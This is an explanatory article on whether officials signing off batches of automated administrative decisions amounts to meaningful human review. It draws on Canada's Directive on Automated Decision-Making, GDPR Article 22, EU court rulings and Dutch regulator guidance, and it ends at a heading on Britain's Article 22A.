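# Meaningful human review of automated administrative decisions, and whether approving cases in batches counts

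## What human review and batch approval are

Human review of automated administrative decisions means that a person checks what a computer system has decided or recommended about someone's benefit, visa, tax bill or licence. The check may come before or after the decision takes effect. Many legal systems require it for at least some decisions. Agencies that handle thousands of cases a month often try to meet the requirement by batch approval, in which an official signs once to make many decisions final. Whether that signature amounts to review depends largely on what the official looked at before signing, which varies widely among the practices called "batch approval".

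### Decisions, systems and the people around them

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects "legal rights, privileges or interests". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing an application for a permit or benefit, judging whether someone may enter the country, appointing a public servant, authorising the sale of a medicine, and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The definition from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which appears in *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, also includes refusals and failures to act where the authority has a duty to act. A decision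 is adverse if it refuses, reduces or withdraws something, or imposes a burden.

Canada defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision. The technology need not involve artificial intelligence; a set of if-then rules qualifies if it replaces judgment. The definition covers software that estimates the probability of fraud or summarises a file for the officer who will decide on eligibility, but not software that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that minimum age.

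A fully automated system makes the decision on its own, while a partially automated one contributes a score, a summary, a recommendation, or a ruling on one of several steps. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses both, as its *Uses of technology across the department* shows. The system gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations with no officer involved. For visitor visa applications from overseas, it approves eligibility in routine cases, and an officer then checks admissibility (security and criminal background) and makes the final decision.

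Partial automation is more common than full automation, at least in European migration and asylum work. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) found that most systems in this field divide a decision into parts and automate some of them. Between 2015 and 2020, for example, the British Home Office used a visa "streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The Home Office told critics that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. That was true, but the tool still influenced the officers' reviews, because they gave more scrutiny to applicants it rated as riskier.

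The reviewer is the person who checks the system's output. The decision-maker is the official to whom the law gives the power to decide, or that official's delegate. One person often fills both roles, but the Canadian guide lists two processes that separate them. In one, the system makes the final decision and an officer reviews it. In the other, the system settles an intermediate point and an officer makes the final decision. That officer is the decision-maker, but reviews the intermediate point only if they look at it again. The roles can also fall to two different people, as when an analyst reads the files and a manager with delegated power signs. The manager may then know almost nothing about the cases, and the analyst who knows them has no power to decide them.

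Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and considers whether to do so. An override is a change to what the system decided or recommended. A reviewer can review meaningfully without overriding anything if the system is right, so a signature on an unchanged list does not show whether the cases were carefully reviewed. Per-case review, the demanding form, requires a person to consider each case on its own material before the decision is final.

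### Why volume forces the question

The question of whether one signature can cover many cases arises when an agency has a large caseload. Britain's settlement scheme for European residents after Brexit had received more than 7.2 million applications by the end of March 2023, according to Palmiotto. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take 1.2 million hours, or roughly 700 working years. The Home Office used automated tools to sort the applications by complexity and assign them to caseworkers, who made the final decisions.

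An agency in this position can hire more people, let cases wait, give each case less time, or stop looking at some of them. Batch approval usually means doing one of the last two, and the records may not show which.

### Five practices under one name

The mildest practice is joint release, in which a reviewer opens and decides each case separately, then releases a day's or a week's cases together. IRCC officers have worked somewhat like this since 2018 with Chinook, an Excel-based tool that gathers an applicant's details onto one screen. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, an officer reviews an application in Chinook and prepares a decision, with reasons if it is a refusal, and the decision then passes into the main case system. Chinook does not make or recommend decisions, and it has raised the number of applications that offices process by up to 35%. The immigration lawyer Steven Meurrens,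 in *Chinook*, summarises a court affidavit in which the department said that officers can see many applications on a single spreadsheet and complete administrative steps "through batch processes".

By the department's account, the officer has seen every case, though perhaps only the fields that the spreadsheet displays. But a witness whose parliamentary testimony is on openparliament.ca suspected that the tool lets officers process applications in bulk without reading the files. The witness complained that the department would not release screenshots that might settle the question. Joint release is hard to detect from the outside, because an officer who skipped the reading would leave much the same list of decisions as one who read every file.

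Under list sign-off, an official receives a list or spreadsheet of cases and approves it as a whole. The official can open the files but doesn't have to, and may have seen only the list, or even just its covering email. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) contains an unusually precise example. In early 2025, US immigration officials ran the records of just under 1.3 million foreign students, in batches, against a national crime database that also includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Staff narrowed the more than 16,000 matches to about 6,400 and sent them to the State Department on spreadsheets, each containing what they could finish in a day.

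One spreadsheet, sent on the afternoon of April 1, had 735 names. At 3:35 the next afternoon, the State Department replied with the students divided into those with and without a valid visa, and asked the Department of Homeland Security to terminate the student records of those without. Fifteen minutes later, or about 1.2 seconds per person on the list, a division chief there ordered the termination of all the records, including those of students with valid visas.

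These cases received some human attention beyond the fifteen minutes. Andre Watson, the official who testified, said that staff had sorted the matches by charge and outcome and had checked each record for criminal history. Judge Ana Reyes saw no individual assessment of whether the plaintiff, whose reckless-driving case had been dismissed, should be in the country. These accounts could both be accurate, because analysts had looked at a match in a database, and a different official gave the order from a list. The two sides also disagreed about how much the order had decided, since the government's lawyer maintained that termination left the students lawfully present. According to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide that the American Institute of Physics updated in March 2026, it is still unclear whether case-by-case review at either department spared anyone.

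In sample-based approval, an agency that cannot read every file checks a sample and approves the rest based on the result. If someone draws the sample at random and judges it carefully, it can support a claim about the batch, such as that its error rate is probably below some figure, but not a claim about any particular person whose file nobody read. IRCC does something loosely similar. According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the department routinely checks that its tools' results are consistent with those of applications that get a full human review. However, this is a check on the tool, and the department does not describe holding back a batch until a sample passes review.

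In approval by exception, the system picks the cases that people will see, and everything it does not flag goes through. Under the EU's rules for ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, the system issues the authorisation automatically if its checks against databases, a watchlist and risk profiles produce no hit. Staff in a national unit handle the hits. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate also automates favourable decisions on family residence and citizenship and sends the remaining cases to a caseworker. However carefully reviewers in such a scheme study the flagged cases, they do not see the others, so they cannot catch a mistake that the system fails to flag. Canada's visitor-record process, for people extending a stay, limits the practice to one part of the decision. The tool approves eligibility in routine cases, but an officer still checks admissibility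 for every application, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding.

The last form is rule-level approval, in which an official approves the rules or the system before any cases arrive. People also call this batch approval, although no batch exists when the official signs. At IRCC, lawyers check proposed rules for conflicts with Canada's constitutional rights charter, policy staff compare them with good practice, migration officers assess whether they fit the programme, and data analysts check that they group applications sensibly. These reviewers may understand the system better than anyone who later works with it, but they have seen only the rules and perhaps test results, not any applicant whose case the rules will decide.

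### Wrong grants and wrong refusals

All five practices let some errors through, and wrong refusals are more likely to come to light than wrong grants. An applicant who is wrongly refused has every reason to object, while one who wrongly receives something has no reason to report it. The harm from a wrong grant falls mostly on other people, such as taxpayers, a rival for a scarce licence, or the public if the licence was for something dangerous. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2003) modelled how this difference affects public agencies. In the model, an official decides whether to give an applicant something, the applicant knows whether the decision was right, and a superior is more likely to investigate after a complaint. Because only wrongly refused applicants complain, a superior who relies on complaints will learn only about wrong refusals.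 Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) makes the same argument with the example of unqualified immigrants, who do not "own up" when an official wrongly admits them.

In the model, an official who fears investigation can also avoid it by granting doubtful cases. When that fear is strong enough, the agency does best to investigate fewer complaints and check more of the cases that nobody complained about. However, Prendergast assumes that applicants know the truth and can complain with almost no effort or expense. Real applicants may not understand why they lost, or may lack the money or energy to appeal, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence about refusals and almost no evidence about grants.

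Some agencies already treat approvals and refusals differently. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, states that the department's tools can approve applications but cannot refuse them or recommend refusal. Officers make every refusal, and they are trained not to treat the lack of an automated approval as a reason to refuse. This protects applicants from mistaken automated refusals. It also means that automation is used mostly for approvals, where mistakes are least likely to produce complaints.

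### An invented agency

An invented agency illustrates these trade-offs. Its system recommends 9,000 grants and 1,000 refusals a month. Unknown to the agency, 180 of the grants and 120 of the refusals are wrong. The overall error rate is 3%, but it is 2% for grants and 12% for refusals. If the agency relied on complaints alone, it could learn of at most the 120 wrong refusals, and would miss the 180 wrong grants, which make up 60% of its errors.

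The agency has four reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for this work, or 480 hours in total. Divided equally among the month's cases, that leaves 2.88 minutes per case to open the file, read it, compare it with the recommendation, decide, and record the result. The table applies the five practices to a month's cases. It assumes that sample-based approval uses a random sample of 500 files and that, in approval by exception, the system flags every refusal and no grants.

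| Practice | What a person sees | Where the 300 errors are |
|---|---|---|
| Joint release after per-case review | 10,000 files, 2.88 minutes each | All 300 pass before a reviewer |
| List sign-off | A list of 10,000 rows, and any files the official chooses to open | Noticeable only if a row looks odd or someone opens the file |
| Sample-based approval | 500 files, up to 57.6 minutes each | About 15 in the sample, about 285 outside it |
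| Approval by exception | 1,000 refusals, up to 28.8 minutes each | 120 wrong refusals pass before a reviewer; 180 wrong grants do not |
| Rule-level approval | The rules and any test results, no files | None passes before a reviewer |

At 2.88 minutes a case, reviewers may miss many of the errors put in front of them, especially because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Reviewers have the least time to notice each error under joint release, which also puts the most errors in front of them.

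## What Canada's Directive requires

An agency with 2.88 minutes per case needs to know whether the law requires a person to look at every file. In most of the Canadian federal government, that depends on the system's risk score. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making lets a system decide cases alone only if its score is low.

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, issued the Directive, and its Secretariat maintains it. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government launched the Directive in March 2019, expected new systems to comply from April 2020, and amended it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 amendments extended it to the government's internal services, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. The current text dates from 24 June 2025.

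### Which systems are in scope

A system falls under the Directive only if it meets all five conditions in the Government of Canada's scope guide. A federal department must use the system and must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020. The system must also contribute to an administrative decision, assist or replace judgment, and affect real clients.

About 97 institutions count as departments under the Directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is not one of them because its founding statute exempts it, so the Directive does not apply to most federal tax decisions. The Canadian Armed Forces are also excluded, although the Department of National Defence is covered.

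The Directive does not apply to older systems until a department significantly modifies them, for example by upgrading their analytical capabilities or applying them to a different group of clients. Security patches and routine maintenance do not count. This could matter for Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department does not regard Chinook as an AI system. That alone would not exempt it, because the Directive is not limited to AI, and the scope guide's examples include tools that present information from several sources to an officer. Chinook's launch in 2018 is a better argument for exemption, unless the department has significantly modified it since 2020.

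Under the condition about judgment, a system that sorts applications by complexity is in scope if a machine defined the criteria, but one that sorts them by age or province under a rule in legislation is not. Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field is also out of scope because it is clerical work. A pilot is in scope if its output affects even a few real clients.

The Directive covers partial automation, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. What the reviewer does matters later, when the department has to show that it meets the requirements for the system's impact level.

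### How the assessment produces an impact level

Departments work out the level with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that they fill in themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk points form the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which is 60 of the 75, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, gives the level:

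| Impact level | Expected impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

The questions appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Some concern the system's role, such as whether it fully or partially automates the decision and whether its task involves judgment or discretion. Others concern the people affected. The department estimates how easily someone could reverse the effects of a decision, how long they could last, how much the decision affects people's economic interests, and how much harm would result if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

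Three features of the scoring can produce a lower level than the stakes of the decision would suggest. One is the weighting, which gives questions about data up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. A system with the maximum score for impact and for the type of decision, and zero for everything else, would score 60 out of 169 points, or 36%, and be at level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows that severe consequences for applicants do not put a system at level III on their own.

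The 15% deduction can also move a system to a lower level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum. With 59 mitigation points it stays at level III, but with 60 its score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it drops to level II. The same can happen at any raw score from 87 to 99, so a single mitigation point can determine whether a person has to make the final decision. The deduction is used regularly. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* put an AI assistant for the federal pay backlog at level II, and in another assessment the department cut a raw score of 54 to 46, also at level II.

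Under the instructions, departments that do not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On risk questions, though, a department that knows little about its system may end up with a lower level than one that has studied it.

Some rules limit these problems. Departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they must publish the second version. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Adding the required safeguards does not by itself lower a system's level, so a department cannot hire reviewers for a level III system and then treat it as level II without completing a new assessment with updated information.

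### What the levels require of people

Appendix C of the Directive lists the requirements for each level. In the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, decisions at levels I and II "may be rendered without direct human involvement". At levels III and IV, the process must include "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human".

The Directive cannot override a statute, so the permission at levels I and II has limits. If an Act of Parliament gives a power to a particular official, a low impact score does not transfer that power to a computer. This is one reason departments have to consult their lawyers at the concept stage.

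In November 2024, during the Directive's fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat circulated new wording for comment in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The table compares the proposed wording with the 2023 text.

| Subject | 2023 text | November 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| People's role at levels I and II | None necessary in individual decisions | None necessary in individual decisions, but people take part in quality assurance and can override the system |
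| People's role at levels III and IV | Specific intervention points, and a human makes the final decision | Clearly defined involvement, and a human makes the final decision; people review outputs for "accuracy and appropriateness" and can override them |
| Record of overrides | No express duty | Departments document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to correct problems |
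| Training | None at level I, rising to recurring courses with proof of completion at level IV | Training suited to each role at every level, recurring at levels III and IV |
| Approval to operate | None at levels I and II, deputy head at III, Treasury Board at IV | Assistant deputy minister at levels I and II, deputy head at III, Treasury Board at IV |

Under the 2023 wording, a department can argue that a person made the final decision without showing that the person checked anything. The proposed wording would also require it to show that the output was reviewed for "accuracy and appropriateness". An output can be accurate, in that it applies the rules correctly to the data, but still be inappropriate because the applicant's circumstances call for discretion.

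However, the proposal was meant to gather comments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so it does not establish what departments must do now. Some people wanted it to go further. In January 2025, AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for stronger human oversight and continuous monitoring, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

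Later guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirms that parts of the proposal were adopted. The current Directive requires departments to approve their impact assessments as well as review them, and it includes a second reporting duty that the 2023 text lacked. The extent of human involvement still rises with the impact level. But the published text differs from the proposal. For instance, the duty to consult lawyers moved from subsection 6.3.10 to 6.3.12.

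Neither that guidance nor the scope guide mentions a review for "accuracy and appropriateness" or a duty to record overrides. Anyone holding a department to either requirement should cite the current Directive, not the proposal. The rule about the final decision is better supported. It was in the 2023 text, the proposal kept it, and *Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, presents it as the current rule, although the paper cites the 2023 version.

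### Who is responsible for what

The Directive assigns most duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior manager two steps below the minister. The deputy head, who is the department's most senior public servant, can name someone else instead. The assistant deputy minister is responsible for the impact assessment, testing for bias, notices and explanations to clients, staff training, and monitoring of results. They must also ensure that the system "allows for human intervention, when appropriate".

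That last duty concerns the system's design, so an override button meets the wording even if each reviewer has a thousand cases waiting and no time to intervene. The Directive sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. The programme's managers make those choices, which is one reason to look first at management rather than the reviewers when reviews are hurried.

Above the assistant deputy minister, the deputy head approves the operation of level III systems and the Treasury Board approves level IV systems. They approve the system without considering any applicant's case. The Chief Information Officer of Canada, who works within the Secretariat, issues guidance, maintains the assessment tool and oversees departments' compliance.

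The 2023 text of the Directive mentions reviewers mainly to require that the department train them. At level II they receive documentation on how the system works, and at level III they must also complete courses. The Directive does not separately require them to look at a file.

At level III, the human who makes the final decision has to be the official who holds the statutory power, or a delegate. Appendix C refers only to "a human", but the Directive defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes. An agency whose analysts read the files while a manager signs must therefore either delegate the power to the analysts or give the manager enough information to decide.

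### Whether signing for a batch counts

Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 proposal mentions batches, defines "final decision" or "human intervention point", or states whether a person must open a file. Whether a batch approval satisfies level III therefore depends on which of two plausible readings one gives the requirement that a human make the final decision.

Under what might be called the signature reading, a human makes the final decision when an authorised person performs the act that gives it legal effect. This reading has some support in the text. The Directive regulates systems and the managers responsible for them, and does not prescribe how officers should work through a file. Senior officials have also long signed decisions that their staff prepared, and the Directive does not expressly end that practice.

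The judgment reading requires the person to consider whether each decision is right. Its best support is the definition of an automated decision system, which depends on whether technology assists or replaces human judgment. If the official only releases the system's result, the system has replaced the official's judgment, even if the official signed the decision. The signature reading would also let a department comply at level III by adding a single click to a process that is fully automatic at level II. It is hard to see why the Secretariat would reserve such a small safeguard for the decisions with the greatest impact.

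The duty to explain refusals gives the judgment reading some further support. Departments must give people a meaningful explanation of "how and why the decision was made", and the 2024 proposal would have required that explanation to cover how officers used the system's output. An official who signed a list could not describe that use truthfully without admitting that nobody had looked at the applicant's file. But this support is limited because the duty also applies at level II, where the system may decide alone.

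Joint release satisfies both readings if the person who read each file also had the power to decide it, because the release is then only an administrative step. If analysts read the files and a manager releases the decisions, the arrangement satisfies the signature reading, under which the manager is the decision-maker. Under the judgment reading, the analysts made the decisions, so the arrangement works only if they hold delegated power.

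The two readings differ most when an official signs off a list of cases. The argument for accepting the signature is that an authorised person acted after the system did and could have opened any file or struck out any row. Under the judgment reading, the signature does not count for any row the official did not consider, because being able to look at a case is different from looking at it. An agency might reply that its list shows every relevant fact, so reading the row amounts to reading the case. That could be true of very simple decisions, but if a few columns and a fixed legal rule settle the outcome, the system may not be replacing judgment at all and might fall outside the Directive. At level III, where the stakes are high and the facts are often complicated, the agency's reply will rarely be convincing.

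With sample-based approval, an official might read 500 files and sign for 10,000. On the signature reading, the official has decided all 10,000, and on better evidence than a bare list. Supporters could add that the official exercised judgment about whether the system was accurate enough to trust. But each administrative decision concerns a particular client, and the sample is no evidence about any one unread file, so on the judgment reading a human has decided only the 500 files the official read.

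In approval by exception, the cases that the system flags satisfy both readings as long as an officer decides them. The unflagged cases fail both if the system decides them by itself, because no person judges them or signs for them. Staff who never learn that a case exists cannot decide it by choosing not to intervene. An agency could have an official sign for the unflagged cases in bulk, but that part of the process would then be list sign-off, and the same dispute would apply.

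Rule-level approval has the weakest claim to count as a human decision, because it would have to treat the official who approved the rules as having decided every later case in advance. At level III, people must intervene "during the decision-making process", but officials approve the rules before any application arrives. The Directive also separately requires the deputy head to approve a level III system before it operates. If this approval counted as the final decision, the requirement for a human decision would add nothing.

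The judgment reading fits the Directive better overall, especially at the levels where the requirement applies. Under this reading, an officer may use summaries and need not read every page, as long as the officer has enough information to disagree with the system and considers whether to do so. The Directive's text does not settle which reading is correct, and Canadian courts have mostly addressed the question indirectly, in cases such as the challenges to refusals that officers prepared with Chinook.

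### The invented agency at level II and level III

Suppose the invented agency, with its 10,000 cases a month and four reviewers, awards small one-off grants, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply the next month. The system's raw score is 80, or 47%, which makes it level II. If the same system instead recommends decisions on long-term income support, someone wrongly refused could lose their home, and the harm could last for years. The raw score rises to 95, or 56%, and the mitigation score is too low for the deduction, so the system is level III.

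The table shows what changes. It uses the 2023 requirements and assumes that the agency spends all its reviewers' time on the cases a person must decide, or on refusals if there are no such cases.

| | Level II: one-off grants | Level III: income support |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may make it | A human must make it |
| Cases that reviewers see | 1,000 refusals, by the agency's choice | All 10,000, on the judgment reading |
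| Time per case | 28.8 minutes | 2.88 minutes |
| Reviewers' training | Documentation | Documentation and courses |
| Outside expert review of the system | At least one expert | At least one expert |
| Approval to operate | None | Deputy head |

With the same staff, the agency spends a tenth as much time on each level III case as on each level II refusal, although the level III cases matter more to the people involved. The Directive requires a human decision but does not specify how many reviewers an agency must have. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 cases would take about 1,667 hours a month, or 14 reviewers instead of four. Matching the 28.8 minutes spent on each level II refusal would take 40 reviewers.

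Under the signature reading, the agency could avoid that expense. Its reviewers could continue to study the 1,000 refusals, and a manager could sign for the 9,000 grants in an afternoon. The other reading would require at least ten more employees, which gives the agency's managers a strong reason to prefer the signature reading.

The agency might also try to lower its impact level by earning mitigation points in the assessment. With a raw score of 95, it needs only 60 points to return to level II. Some measures that earn points, such as better audit trails or an easier recourse process, would help applicants, but none would replace the individual decision they would lose.

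### Exceptions and non-compliance

A department that cannot meet a requirement can apply for an exception by identifying the requirement and explaining why it cannot comply. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request, which then goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The invented agency could apply for an exception to let its system issue level III grants. This would at least put its reasons in writing, unlike relying on a generous reading of "final decision".

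National security systems are exempt from the Directive under a broader policy on government services and technology. The Government of Canada's scope guide still advises departments to comply as far as they can without harming national security. It suggests, for example, that a department could withhold sensitive information and still meet every other requirement.

Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a breach can lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board finds appropriate. The text also refers to a general compliance framework with consequences for institutions and individual employees. The 2024 proposal dropped this section. That change alone would probably not have exempted departments from sanctions, since the Act and the framework exist independently of the Directive.

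These consequences fall on the government's own institutions and staff. The 2023 text does not invalidate a decision because a department broke the Directive, nor does it create a new right of appeal. It requires departments to offer clients any recourse already available to them. An applicant whose level III refusal came from a list that nobody read would therefore have to challenge it under ordinary administrative law, perhaps citing the Directive as evidence of how the department should have behaved.

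### What published assessments reveal about reviewers

Applicants and their lawyers can look for that evidence in the impact assessments, which departments publish online. Canada's Open Government Portal lists assessments of systems for work permits, passports and veterans' disability benefits, among others. In November 2025 the government released an early version of a public register of its AI systems, which draws partly on these assessments.

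The assessments describe what a system does and which rules apply to it. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a tool that helps prioritise active employment insurance claims. The tool scored 30 and is at level I, so it may operate without direct human involvement. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) introduces the assessment of a search tool for the advisors who resolve federal employees' pay problems. The tool summarises the relevant pay policies and links to the original documents, so that advisors can spend more time on complex or sensitive files. Advisors can check a summary against the linked documents, but the links are not evidence that they do.

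Das and colleagues studied the published assessment of the immigration department's triage system for visitor visas, an expert review of the system, and applicants' discussions on Reddit. They found that the official documents emphasised transparency and procedural safeguards, while applicants used one another's experiences to piece together how decisions were made. They attribute part of this gap to the format of the assessment, which relies heavily on predefined questions, many with yes-or-no or graded answers. A department can truthfully report that its process includes human oversight whether its officers read each file or just sign a list of cases.

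The government has since expanded the questionnaire and given departments more room to explain their answers. In the 2025 version, departments describe the system's role in the decision, its output and the criteria it applies, and say whether the project will have major effects on the number or roles of staff. But none of the questions about the decision and its impact covers how many cases a reviewer handles, how long each takes, or whether one signature can finalise several cases.

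## How European, British and American rules define meaningful involvement

Canada's Directive requires a human to make the final decision at higher impact levels, but it does not define what that person must do. European data protection law restricts decisions that machines make alone, so regulators there have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

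### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions and protect the people affected. Public authorities mostly rely on the last of these.

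The European regulators' joint guidelines of 2018 treat a decision as solely automated, and so subject to Article 22, when a person routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid the restriction by paying someone to click "approve". In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised what it and its European counterparts expected. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, and must have the "authority and competence" to go against it. The joint guidelines add that reviewers should consider all the relevant data.

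A decision that receives only token human review counts as automated, so the authority needs a legal basis and safeguards for it. Token review does not in itself make the decision unlawful, but an authority that believes its reviewers are doing enough may not have arranged the legal basis or the safeguards.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, which helped with the case, described a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed the fine, which covers incidents between 2018 and 2022,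 according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case gives little guidance on how much human review would have been enough.

### What the Dutch regulator expects of a reviewer

The same Dutch authority has published some of the most detailed advice on that question. In July 2025 it issued guidance on meaningful human intervention for organisations in every sector. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the guidance's four-part framework. Two weeks later the authority applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

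According to that letter, a review may not be meaningful if the official cannot take individual circumstances into account or cannot see all the data relevant to the decision, including anything further the taxpayer could supply. The official must be trained, understand at least in outline how the tool selected the case, and be willing to go against the tool when necessary. Time pressure or a confusing system can undermine the review so much that the decision still counts as solely automated.

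The last point matters for the invented agency, whose reviewers have 2.88 minutes per case. The regulator sets no minimum time, so the agency could not be sure it was breaking the rule. But it could not defend its reviews just by showing that each reviewer had opened the file and had the power to change the result.

The tax administration had more than 100 tools for selecting returns and other cases for attention, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know about the rest. The regulator told it to find out whether the reported intervention was meaningful. There was some reason to doubt that it was, because officials would struggle to understand tools that their own organisation could not describe. For more than a quarter of the tools, the administration did not state how many selection rules they contained,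 and for almost 15% nobody had recorded how the selection criteria came about.

A person must also step in after the system makes its choice and before that choice has consequences, according to an earlier opinion, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A later appeal to a human is a safeguard for people who have already received an automated decision, but the original decision still counts as automated.

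### Scores that others follow

At many agencies, one body or system produces a score and an official elsewhere makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

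The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not cover the score. The applicant then could not get an explanation from the bank, because only SCHUFA knew how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object.

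The ruling concerned a private lender, but its reasoning also fits an agency whose officials nearly always follow a fraud score or an eligibility recommendation. Splitting the work between two offices would not avoid the problem, because the scoring could be the decision even if someone in the second office signs. An agency whose manager signs whatever the system and its analysts recommend faces the same problem.

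The meaning of "draws strongly" is less clear when reviewers are careful. An official might read every file carefully and still agree with an accurate system 99% of the time. The Court did not set a threshold or consider such a case. A high rate of agreement is a good reason to investigate, but an agency could respond with evidence that its officials weighed other information and changed the result when warranted. Without such evidence, near-total agreement looks much like the bank's behaviour in SCHUFA.

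### Hits and non-hits

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passenger records to a national unit, which compares them with databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must review every positive match individually "by non-automated means" before police or other authorities act on it, but the directive does not require them to review records that produce no match. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, but interpreted it narrowly and specified in more detail what the review must involve.

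The Court noted that human review found at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 to be false positives. It required member states to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for judging whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The unit must keep records of the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the system disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

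The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention, partly because people cannot effectively challenge a match that nobody can explain. The Dutch regulator cites this passage in its opinion on tax selection. It concludes that authorities may not use a selection rule if its criteria cannot be properly tested, as with the weights in a neural network.

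Passengers who produce no match do not get an individual review. This usually does them no harm, since they remain free to travel. The requirement therefore protects passengers from wrongful suspicion but does little to catch dangerous people whom the system misses.

An agency can apply this reasoning to approval by exception only if not being flagged is good for the applicant. If the system flags suspicious claims and pays the rest, the unflagged claimants resemble the passengers without a match. But if it flags promising applications for an officer and rejects the rest, the unflagged applicants need a review most.

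However, even a favourable result can be an automated decision. A passenger without a match boards the plane, while an unflagged claimant receives a decision with legal effects. The Dutch regulator addressed this difference in its tax opinion. The Dutch system applies selection rules to every income tax return. Officials examine the returns it selects, and the system issues assessments for the rest without human involvement.

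An official checks each selected tax return to see whether the assumption behind the selection is true of that taxpayer. For example, if a rule selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official checks whether this homeowner has made one. The regulator considers this check meaningful as long as the official knows how the selection rule works, in which case the resulting assessment falls outside Article 22.

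The unselected returns have also been profiled, because sorting 1% of people into a high-risk group puts the other 99% into a low-risk one. But the regulator reasoned that the profile does not affect what an unselected taxpayer owes, since the system calculates the tax from the return and from data that banks and employers supply. The assessment is an automated decision that Dutch law allows, and the country's general administrative law provides the safeguards.

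This gives agencies a workable way to treat the two groups differently, although it is one regulator's opinion and no court has confirmed it. But selection can itself harm people if it leads to intrusive checks year after year, or if the authority automatically shares the risk label with other bodies. If the software alone determines who receives a home visit, the regulator would treat that choice as an automated decision, even though an official makes the visit.

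### Britain's Article 22A

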